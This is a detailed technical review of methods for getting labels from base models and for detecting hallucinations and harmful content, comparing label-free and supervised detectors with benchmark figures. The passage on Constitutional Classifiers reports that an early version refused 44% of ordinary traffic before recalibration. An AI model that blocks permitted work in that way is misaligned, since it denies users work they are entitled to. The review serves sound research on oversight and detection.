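The natural floor is the accuracy of the same base models with no examples in the prompt, about 48% on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA. With that floor, internal coherence maximization recovered (77.0 − 48) / (78.1 − 48) = 96% of the gap on GSM8K and (90.9 − 60) / (92.0 − 60) = 97% on TruthfulQA. Contrast-consistent search recovered 63% and 9%, even though the researchers used the true labels to choose its best layer and direction. Labels from GPT-4o recovered 90% and 68%, so on TruthfulQA the base model's own labels were much better training data than GPT-4o's.

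The remaining difference of 1.1 points on each task is too small to measure reliably. A single score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points on GSM8K, which had 2,971 test examples, and about 1.8 points on TruthfulQA, which had 1,000. The GSM8K gold labels also came partly from an AI judge, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the intermediate steps of each solution.

The table gives no supervised ceiling for Alpaca, so the gap recovered has no clear meaning there. Internal coherence maximization beat training on crowd labels that each reflected one person's judgement, whereas the test labels were the majority view of four people. More careful training labels might have done better. The lead was also only 2.5 points on 933 test pairs, which could be chance if the two detectors differed on more than about 15% of them.

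The kind of mistake in the labels mattered as well as the number. The researchers took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as the algorithm's. In the model's prompt, these labels worked substantially worse than the algorithm's on every task. A likely reason is that the algorithm's mistakes follow the model's own concept of the task, while random mistakes follow no pattern.

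### An assistant trained on its own labels

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial scale, with the base version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They needed a reward model, a detector that scores replies so that an assistant can learn to write ones that score well. The original search was unsuitable because it puts every labelled example into one prompt, and real conversations are long. Instead, they split the data into parts and relabelled each part using the model trained on the others. Where two labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was more confident about.

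The researchers labelled 5,000 pairs of replies in this way and trained a reward model on them. They trained another on human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses for its products. They used each reward model to train an assistant, then scored both assistants' answers with a reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants scored equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect that the human labels were of higher quality. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a June 2025 summary by the same team, had reported that the unsupervised assistant won outright, but that experiment used the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

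The reward models themselves, which are closer to the detectors an operator would buy labels for, were less evenly matched. On Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the unsupervised one. It scored 66% on two difficult test sets, where most of the others were close to guessing. However, the unsupervised reward model beat one trained on only 512 human labels by 6%.

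The unsupervised version still needed people to write the task description ("Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B") and decide which labels contradict each other. The description has to name something the model already understands, so the algorithm could not, for example, identify someone's private preference for poems about the sun.

### A re-examination with simpler methods

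In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined which parts of the algorithm were responsible for its performance. They used the same datasets to test simpler methods built from its components, without the mutual-predictability score.

The simplest method was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Depending on the dataset, this recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and a prompt with many gold-labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of gold-labelled examples, so the labels could hardly have mattered there. The model needed little more than to see what kind of question to expect and how to answer. Gold labels did matter on GSM8K, where random labels reached about 61% and gold labels about 68%.

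Bootstrapping made up most of the remaining difference. The researchers had the model label some examples with nothing else in the prompt. They put eight of those labels into new prompts to label more examples, then put 128 of the new labels into a final prompt. When they also repaired contradictions after each round, this recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. A version that trained the model on its own labels recovered 91% to 99% of the gap to training on gold labels. The results were this close with about 2,000 training examples, but gold labels did clearly better with roughly ten times as many.

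The floor that Wen and colleagues measured may have been too low. Their prompts ended in a space, which Llama models normally process as part of the following word. After a stray space, the models tend to produce a number, so "The capital of France is " leads to a distance instead of "Paris". Removing the space slightly improved the answers when the prompt had no examples, and improved them more when it had randomly labelled examples. A higher floor would barely change the share of the gap that internal coherence maximization recovers, because its score is so close to the ceiling. On GSM8K, raising the floor from 48% to 61% lowers that share only from 96% to 94%. The more serious problem for the algorithm is that methods needing much less compute perform nearly as well.

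Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA result was not fully label-free. Wen and colleagues describe their consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but in practice it required answers to the same question to receive the same label if they shared a gold label. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and four of the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The first three are obviously wrong because they are capitals, so the rule marks Saint Petersburg wrong too, whether or not the model knows that Istanbul is bigger. Wen and colleagues had guarded against leaks by rerunning the algorithm on a copy of the data without labels, but that would not help if the copy still recorded which answers belonged together. The leak probably explains only part of the 90.9%, because dropping the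 consistency rule on TruthfulQA made results only moderately worse in Wen and colleagues' own tests.

The most troubling finding for potential users is that the algorithm's results were hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They confirmed with the original team that they had used the same settings, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have given good labels, but an operator without gold labels cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

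The search is also slow. Each step recomputes the probability of every label so far, so labelling n examples takes at least n²/2 runs of the model. That is about 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia H200 chips took hours, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Researchers disagree about what makes the algorithm work. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability, since removing the consistency rule often left the best results intact and mainly made results less reliable. In the comments on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the LessWrong post that announced the algorithm, a researcher who supervised follow-up work now doubts that mutual predictability is essential, and another who tried to replicate the results found consistency much more important. The simpler methods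 do not settle the question. Bootstrapping chooses each label to fit the labels already in the prompt, so it tends to raise mutual predictability without computing it.

Bootstrapping with a consistency check is cheap enough for an operator to try before buying labels. A label-free method that only matches its performance has not been shown to add much.

### Why coherent labels are often right

It may seem that these methods create information from nothing. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that it comes from the text on which the model originally trained. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, …, aₖ as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

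χ = Σₙ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

The negative of χ is the number of bits needed to write down the answers for someone who has the same model. Coherent answers need few bits because each one helps predict the next.

In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it, and split evenly and independently between mustard and other sauces on burgers, and between ketchup and other sauces on fries. Mustard is then more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries (35% against 30% in both cases). But only 17.5% of people choose mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries, so mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, and takes 1.7 bits to describe instead of 2.5. Similarly, a model may get individual questions wrong and still give the highest probability to the right set of answers.

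Internal coherence maximization measures mutual predictability, which is slightly different from coherence. Mutual predictability is how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, while coherence uses only the earlier answers. Suppose 2% of people had mayonnaise on both of two foods and nobody had it on just one. Each choice would predict the other perfectly, so the pair would get the highest possible mutual predictability despite being rare. Its coherence would be low because the pair is improbable. This is also why a set of labels that are all "True" can score so highly without a separate check for contradictions.

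The theory treats coherence as a form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated solutions so that a learner does not simply memorise its training data. Suppose the developer checks a set of answers against N randomly chosen gold labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on those N examples differs from the accuracy on all the questions by at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

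If 1,000 answers take 100 bits to describe, 1,000 gold labels guarantee (at δ = 0.05) that the two accuracies are within 32 percentage points of each other, and 10,000 labels guarantee that they are within 10. Less coherent answers would need more labels for the same guarantee. Qiu and colleagues also prove that the best model for measuring coherence is the one closest to the process that produces correct answers, which they argue is, in practice, a pretrained language model.

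This explains where the information could come from, but it doesn't guarantee that a label-free method will work. The proofs assume some gold labels. For coherence without labels, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture, supported by an informal argument, in which the original training text serves as the labelled examples. Their optimality theorem is about worst-case accuracy, so another form of regularisation could do better in typical cases, and they have not run that comparison. The mathematics covers internal coherence maximization only approximately, because the two scores differ.

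Their experiments support the basic idea. The researchers asked GPT-5 to solve hard mathematics problems, sometimes honestly and sometimes with wrong but convincing solutions. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read solutions one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems helped to predict one another more than deceptive ones did.

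Pushing coherence too far can make a model's answers worse. In another test, a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems to make them more coherent. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to an average of 45.9% in the best round of each run, but fell to 35.6% after 40 rounds. As in the failed Alpaca reruns, someone would need gold labels to know when to stop. In a test that the researchers describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its answers to twelve science questions and four emotional ones. By the end, it answered all of them in the same emotional style, and called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

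Coherence therefore leads to the truth only if no other pattern connects the answers better. Canavan and colleagues added a competing pattern to GSM8K by having a character in the prompt agree with one of the two proposed solutions, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tested lost more than 10 points of accuracy.

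## Detecting hallucinations with and without labels

To catch hallucinations, an operator can use a ready-made score, train a probe on labels generated by a program, or train one on answers already known to be right or wrong. Ready-made scores are the natural place to start because they need no training data, and some need only the model's text.

### Scores that need no training

A language model gives a probability to each token it writes. Perplexity combines these into one score for the answer:

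perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | all earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and yₜ is the token at position t. Perplexity is 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and 2 if every token had a probability of one half. High perplexity may mean that the model was guessing, but it may also mean that there were many good ways to word a true answer.

In self-evaluation, the model grades its own answer. Li and colleagues show the model the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is "Correct" or "Incorrect", and use one minus the probability of "Correct" as the hallucination score. A simpler version asks the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. This version needs only the model's text output, but its AUROC averaged 0.58 across the tasks in their benchmark, OpenHalDet, compared with 0.66 for the version that uses probabilities.

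Other scores compare several answers to the same question, on the theory that a model's inventions vary more than its knowledge. SelfCheckGPT samples K extra answers and uses a second model to estimate the probability that each one contradicts each sentence of the original answer. The score is that of the worst sentence:

S = maxⱼ (1/K) Σₖ Pr(sample k contradicts sentence j).

Suppose the second sentence gives a date, and four of five samples each have a 0.9 probability of contradicting it, while the fifth has a 0.1 probability. The sentence's score is the average, 0.74, and the whole answer gets the same score if no other sentence scores higher.

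Semantic entropy sorts the sampled answers into clusters with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model again decides. If p_c is the share of samples in cluster c, the score is

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, in ten different wordings.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
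| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The score would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10 = 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. Without clustering, the score in this example would also be 2.30, because no two answers are worded the same. A more refined version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Both versions produce one score per question, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" would both get 0.90.

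### Training a probe without human labels

Sampling ten answers to every question is slow. A semantic entropy probe avoids this because the developer samples only once, on a set of training questions, and trains the probe to predict from the activations of a single answer whether semantic entropy is high. This requires no human labels, but the probe learns to detect uncertainty rather than error.

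Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, try to get labels from the pile of unchecked answers that any deployed model produces. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the activation vector at the last token of each answer, and subtract the average vector to get **f**ᵢ.
2. Find the k directions **v**₁, …, **v**ₖ along which these vectors vary most, with strengths σ₁, …, σₖ (the singular values).
3. Give each answer the score ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ(**f**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)², which is large for answers far from the centre along those directions.
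4. Label answers above a threshold as hallucinated and the rest as truthful, and train a small neural network on these labels.

The method assumes that most answers are true and that the false ones are outliers. If the answers differ more in topic or style than in truth, the main directions will reflect topic or style.

On Llama-2-7B's answers to TruthfulQA, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for the same kind of network trained on the true labels and 0.680 for the next-best label-free method. The test set had only about 204 questions, so an AUROC near 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, and the small difference between HaloScope and the supervised network could be due to chance. HaloScope also relied on some labels, because Du and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. The supervised network had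 only about 513 labelled answers to train on. A fairer comparison would be between HaloScope and a network trained on the same 100 answers.

In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) use a model's self-evaluation to label the training data for a probe. Llama-3.1-8B reasons step by step about whether a statement is true and then states its confidence, which becomes the label. The probe reads the model's activations at the end of that reasoning. The supervised ceiling is the same probe trained on the same activations with the true labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the floor for the gap recovered is the same model's accuracy when asked a plain question.

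| Dataset | Plain question | Self-labelled probe | Supervised ceiling | Gap recovered | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | 85.4 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 85% | 91.0 |
| HaluEval 2.0 | 63.7 | 70.6 | 76.7 | 53% | 75.6 |
| HELM | 60.2 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 47% | 69.6 |

True-False consists mostly of short statements about familiar subjects such as animals and cities. Llama can check most of these itself, and true labels add less than a point. True labels add 6 points on HaluEval 2.0, which contains ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, and 9 points on HELM, which contains six older models' continuations of Wikipedia articles. Prompting GPT-4o, a stronger model, without labels comes within about a point of the supervised probe on True-False and HaluEval 2.0, but is 8 points behind on HELM.

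A developer can also take labels from a grounding check, which compares a model's answer with a source. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, had Llama-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages. One check searched the response for the reference answer, first word for word and then by similarity of meaning. If the passage did not contain the answer, this check searched the response for phrases such as "cannot determine". Separately, Mistral-7B judged whether the passage supported the response, and its verdicts became the training labels.

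The best of five probes reached an AUROC of 0.858 on 5,000 new answers, and the simplest reached 0.744. Both figures measure how well a probe predicts Mistral's verdicts, and nobody checked how often those verdicts were correct. The word-matching check also relies on reference answers that people wrote for the benchmark, which an operator's traffic doesn't have.

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, applied a similar approach to questions about the news. The model GLM-5.1 compared each answer with reference evidence and marked the false passages, and a small classifier learned to predict those marks from the answering model's internal signals. The classifier reached an average AUROC of up to 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for individual tokens. Its training used labels from an AI judge, although Fonseca and colleagues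 call it unsupervised.

### Logistic regression on labelled answers

The simplest detector to train on labelled answers is a logistic regression probe on the model's activations. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 activations per layer, so a probe on one layer has about 4,000 weights and can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. The usual remedy is an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small by adding a multiple of the sum of their squares to the loss.

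Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked whether anything more elaborate is worthwhile. They tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on three datasets. Most of what the probe uses is the difference between two averages,

**δ** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₀,

where **μ**₁ is the average activation vector for hallucinated answers and **μ**₀ the average for factual ones. Scoring answers only by their position along **δ** gave an AUROC of 0.834. Logistic regression on all the activations gave 0.928 without the penalty and 0.952 with a strong one.

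A small neural network, tuned just as carefully, scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset. None of the more complicated designs tested on single datasets did better. The choice of layer also mattered little, since always using the middle layer gave 0.941. A developer who has labels can therefore start with a penalised logistic regression on the middle layer and put the remaining effort into the labels.

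### How far labelled probes are ahead

Lee and colleagues ran label-free methods on the same examples. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the three models. SAPLMA is an earlier supervised detector, a small neural network that takes activations as input.

| Detector | Trained on true labels | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 0.594 | 0.445 | 0.560 | 0.533 |
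| Contrast-consistent search | No | 0.564 | 0.519 | 0.528 | 0.537 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.576 | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| Self-evaluation | No | 0.621 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.660 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | Yes | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The experiment's design probably exaggerates the 29-point lead over self-evaluation, which would otherwise justify a large labelling budget. In this paired-example design, the model only reads existing factual and hallucinated answers. Perplexity then measures how predictable someone else's wording is to the model, which is weak evidence of whether the model would have been guessing. HaloScope's developers built it for a model's own output, so this test doesn't suit it either.

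The design can also help the supervised probe, because a probe trained with labels can learn any difference in style between the true and false answers. Lee and colleagues ruled out length, which on its own gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, but the answers could differ in many other ways. They also ran a small test on answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote itself. The direction **δ** from the ready-made TruthfulQA answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions, which is no better than guessing, so the difference it captures in the ready-made answers does not distinguish the model's own right answers from its wrong ones.

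OpenHalDet is closer to real use because its detectors score answers the model under study wrote. Its 17 datasets cover eight kinds of task. The table shows AUROC averaged over four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Length-normalised entropy, the best ready-made score for science, averages token log-probabilities over several sampled answers.

| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Best ready-made score | HaloScope | Semantic entropy probe | SAPLMA |
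|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.73 (self-evaluation) | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.69 (perplexity) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.79 (self-evaluation) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Science | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 (length-normalised entropy) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
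| Code | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 (self-evaluation) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.77 (perplexity) | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 (perplexity) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

On question answering, the supervised lead over self-evaluation is 5 points instead of 29. The lead over perplexity is 12 points on tool use, where the model has to write a correct call to a piece of software, but there is no lead on summaries, mathematics, code and multilingual reading. Using perplexity for every task gives an average score 7 points below SAPLMA's. Choosing the best ready-made score for each task would reduce the gap to 3 points, but identifying the best one requires labels. SAPLMA is not always the best trained detector. PRISM, which is also supervised, scores 0.77 on science and 0.66 on summaries.

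The methods in between do poorly. HaloScope does worse than perplexity on every task, even though Li and colleagues tuned it with labels. Semantic entropy performs close to chance on mathematics, perhaps because its samples are long worked solutions. If the second model classifies all five solutions to each question as different in meaning, every question gets the same score. The semantic entropy probe beats semantic entropy on all eight tasks, possibly because the probe averages out some of the noise in its training values, each of which comes from only five samples.

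Two features of the benchmark affect the size of the gap. First, its gold labels come from GPT-4o-mini, which favours the supervised detectors, as explained earlier. Second, none of the more than 500 scores in the full results is below 0.5, the level of guessing, although many are just above it. With so many scores near 0.5, some should fall below it, as perplexity's did on HaluEval in Lee and colleagues' tests. The benchmark probably used labels to choose which end of each scale counted as hallucinated, which would raise the scores of the weakest label-free methods.

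*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for answers that models had written unprompted, which neither earlier comparison did. In its benchmark, TRIVIA+, three models answer questions from supplied documents of up to 94,000 characters. Trained annotators checked each sentence against the document, with up to six votes per sentence. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the labelled answers and compared it with a prompted judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

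On TRIVIA+, the judge scored 0.694 and the fine-tuned model 0.663. Adding three labelled mistakes to the judge's prompt did not help (0.692). The fine-tuned model scored higher than the judge on RAGTruth, another human-labelled set (0.671 to 0.617), and on HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 had produced wrong answers on request (0.996 to 0.825). Labels therefore added 17 points on constructed errors, but between −3 and +5 points on errors that models made unprompted. Anyone who estimates the value of labels from constructed errors is likely to overestimate it.

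These scores leave plenty of room for improvement. About 35% of the TRIVIA+ answers contain a hallucination, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.52. For documents of more than 5,000 characters, the fine-tuned model scored 0.504 and the judge 0.621. Annotators also find long documents the hardest to check, so human labels are most expensive for the documents on which the fine-tuned model did worst.

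### Moving a probe to another dataset

A supervised detector's lead is less useful if it disappears when users change topic. Lee and colleagues trained probes for Mistral-7B on one of three datasets and tested them on another. Even after each probe was adapted with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, AUROC averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset from the start. Self-evaluation averaged 0.660 on the same datasets, although that figure covers three models, so the lead shrank from 29 points to about 4. On HaluEval, self-evaluation scored 0.812, higher than both probes trained on other datasets (0.746 and 0.742).

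The directions **δ** explain the loss. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Its absolute value averaged 0.12 between datasets, so a probe that uses one dataset's direction captures little of another's. Between two halves of TruthfulQA with different categories of question, it was 0.85. Lee and colleagues conclude that different kinds of hallucination leave different traces in the model. That may be right, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of how people built the dataset, because the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a method of construction, while the three datasets do not.

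The self-labelled probe of Srey and colleagues generalized better. They trained it on one of six topics or sources and tested it on the other five. Accuracy fell by an average of about 3 points compared with a probe trained on the test topic. The largest fall was 10 points, and some probes improved. This probe reads activations from the model's own check of a statement, and the judgment that a statement looks wrong may be similar across subjects. Its accuracy was also lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

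An operator who pays for labels should therefore take the examples from their own traffic. Even a large, carefully labelled public dataset is a poor substitute, and answers that someone else wrote may be worse still. The operator should also expect to buy more labels when the traffic changes, and should first check whether training a new probe on those labels alone works better than adapting the old one.

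### Training and testing on wrong labels

Careful human labels cost more than quick ones, so it matters how much damage wrong labels do. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several versions of the TRIVIA+ training labels and tested each resulting model on the clean human labels.

| Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Clean human labels | 0.663 |
| AI-judge labels | 0.643 |
| 15% wrong, from selected annotators who disagreed with the majority | 0.638 |
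| 15% wrong, from disagreeing votes chosen at random | 0.632 |
| 15% wrong, flipped at random | 0.631 |

Training on wrong labels lowered the score by 2 or 3 points. According to the paper's introduction, realistic mistakes do much more harm than random ones, but its results show no clear difference between them. Replacing the human labels with a judge model's verdicts lowered the score by only 2 points, which may be due to chance. The judge model used directly as the detector beat all five fine-tuned versions of Mistral, so neither kind of label was worth using for fine-tuning Mistral on this benchmark.

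Cheap crowd labels could be worse than anything in the table. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, so one vote per sentence would give about 23% wrong labels. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The AI judge was roughly as reliable as one annotator, at about 75%, although it judged whole answers rather than sentences.

Wrong labels do far more harm in the test set than in training. When Chen and colleagues tested the judge with three examples in its prompt, its F1 was 0.929 against AI-judge labels but only 0.692 against human labels. The gap was smaller for the fine-tuned model, which scored 0.708 against AI-judge labels and 0.663 against human labels. A buyer who tested on AI-judge labels would have concluded that the prompted judge was nearly perfect and needed no further work. If the budget covers only a few hundred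 careful human labels, they are worth more in the test set than in training.

### Errors the model repeats with confidence

Perplexity, agreement between samples and semantic entropy all measure uncertainty, which works well when the model is making something up. But if the model had learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all ten samples would be "Sydney" and the semantic entropy would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Fonseca and colleagues point out that when a model copies an error from its training data or a retrieved document, it appears certain in both its samples and its internal signals. They tested mainly on events after the model's training, where most wrong answers are made up, so we can learn little about copied errors from their results.

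These errors limit what any uncertainty score can achieve. Suppose that a share r of the hallucinations are errors the model repeats as steadily as its true answers. The score can only guess on these, so even if it ranks every other hallucination perfectly,

AUROC ≤ (1 − r) × 1 + r × ½ = 1 − r/2.

If r is 40%, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.80, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate cannot exceed 60.4%. Sampling more answers would not raise either limit.

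Results on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, fit this account. Du and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 on Llama-2-7B's answers to trivia questions but 0.62 on its answers to TruthfulQA. For OPT-6.7B, the figures were 0.70 and 0.52. Uncertainty scores can also be high when the answers are correct. If someone asks for the name of a novel by Dickens, ten samples may give ten different correct titles, which puts semantic entropy at its maximum.

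A model that has learned a misconception will usually mark it correct when evaluating its own answers, and a probe trained on the model's confidence has the same fault. Ground-truth labels can help if the activations differ when the model repeats a myth, and the supervised network of Du and colleagues reached 0.81 on TruthfulQA. But if the model represents a false claim exactly as it represents a true one, no number of labels will let a probe tell them apart. Catching that error requires checking the claim against a source outside the model that does not contain the same mistake.

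## Detecting toxic and harmful content with and without labels

Whether a comment is toxic depends partly on the reader, whereas the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is false for everyone. A forum for political argument may allow a remark that a forum for schoolchildren removes, without either being wrong. Each platform's policy defines what counts as toxic, and its moderators decide what the policy means in practice. Human labels for toxicity therefore partly determine the correct answers that a detector has to match.

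A detector's accuracy can depend on whose judgments it is tested against. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) studied toxicity as young people judge it and found that Perspective API gave the right label only 44% of the time. Perspective was trained on other people's ratings, so it may still predict those people's judgments well.

Methods that search a model's activations without labels are poorly suited to detecting toxic and harmful content. They sometimes find toxicity even when a developer wants another property, but the activations don't show which platform's rule applies. Operators instead prompt a model with the written policy, or train a classifier on people's judgements or on synthetic examples of the policy.

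### Prompting a model with the policy

A prompted judge can take the platform's policy as its instructions, and it often reasons about which rules apply before giving a verdict. If the verdicts look wrong, the developer can edit the policy and try again without retraining the model. Any capable chat model can act as the judge, and some companies release models trained for the task. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, so developers who use these models without collecting labels may still benefit from labels that OpenAI collected.

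A policy given to a model for moderating content has to be detailed. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. The policy they used had 242 words describing the labels, 1,574 words of principles and 1,198 words of detailed rules. Given only the label descriptions, models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers used those of Hive, the service that automates six of Bluesky's nine main labels.

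A model may not use all of a long policy. When Majumdar and colleagues asked the model Gemma 4 to cite the rules behind each of its decisions on 1,000 posts, it left half of the 177 rules uncited, although some may not have applied to any post. Neumann and Turk (2026) argue more generally in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a policy in a prompt cannot fully control a model's behaviour.

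Examples of past moderation decisions can replace a detailed written policy in the prompt. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59 when given ten typical moderated posts for each label, compared with 0.60 when given the full policy, but the prompt with examples cost 2.7 times as much to run. This suggests that a developer who already has a good written policy gains little from adding labelled examples to the prompt.

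### Training on people's judgements

The standard public dataset for training toxicity classifiers is Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites. Crowd raters read each comment without seeing the one it replied to and rated it "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". A developer training a classifier combines these ratings into a label, for example by calling a comment toxic if at least half its raters chose "very toxic" or "toxic". The developer then fine-tunes a language model to predict the label from the text and sets a threshold above which a comment is flagged.

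A classifier trained this way isn't given the raters' instructions, so it has to infer the rule from what the toxic examples have in common. If the rule changes, the developer needs new labels. But the classifier can learn patterns in the raters' judgement that nobody wrote down. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) collected 11,498 human-labelled examples and trained BERT, a small language model, on about 10,000 of them. BERT scored an F1 of 0.78 on the test set, compared with 0.59 for Perspective API, but it had an advantage because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels.

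Developers can also download a guard model, a classifier that another company has trained to recognise harmful requests and replies. According to *TRACE* (2026), training sets for these models range from 10,500 examples for Google's ShieldGemma to 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Each guard model has learned its maker's definition of harm, which may differ from that of the developer using it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that safety policies vary across public test sets and across guard models. Qwen3Guard therefore has a third label, "controversial", which developers can treat as safe or unsafe.

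### Training on synthetic examples of a policy

The third approach turns a written policy into training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used it at Anthropic to block information about chemical weapons:

1. People write a "constitution", which lists kinds of content to block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as high-school chemistry.
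2. A model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. These are constructed labels, because the category and instructions determine them.
3. A prompted model removes refusals, which would otherwise carry the wrong label.
4. Translation and paraphrasing make the examples more varied.
5. The developer adds harmless text collected from contractors, fine-tunes a classifier, and sets its threshold partly on real conversations.

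The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of harms. Including examples of permitted content improved detection by over 40% at a fixed false-positive rate. Classifiers also worked better when they started from a base model than from a chat model. The researchers think that chat training had given the model a broader concept of harm, which interfered with the specific rule.

An early version of the classifiers refused 44% of ordinary traffic. After the researchers expanded the list of permitted content and recalibrated the thresholds, a later version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. This was a smaller increase than that caused by any of three prompted detectors built on a larger model, including one with 32 examples in its prompt. False alarms were still common near the boundary of the rule. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the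 chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in a much harder science test.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a probe that reads the activations of the model it protects. Each training label covers a whole exchange, though the harmful part may come late. The probe's raw score is averaged over the latest 16 tokens to give z̄ₜ, and the loss is

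L = Σₜ wₜ × CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ).

CE is the cross-entropy between the label y and the probe's prediction. The weights wₜ are largest where the probe predicts harm most strongly, so the loss penalizes false alarms in harmless exchanges heavily but gives little weight to the innocent opening of a harmful exchange. The labels came from an existing classifier, and labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well. Training on more than a quarter of the data did not improve results further.

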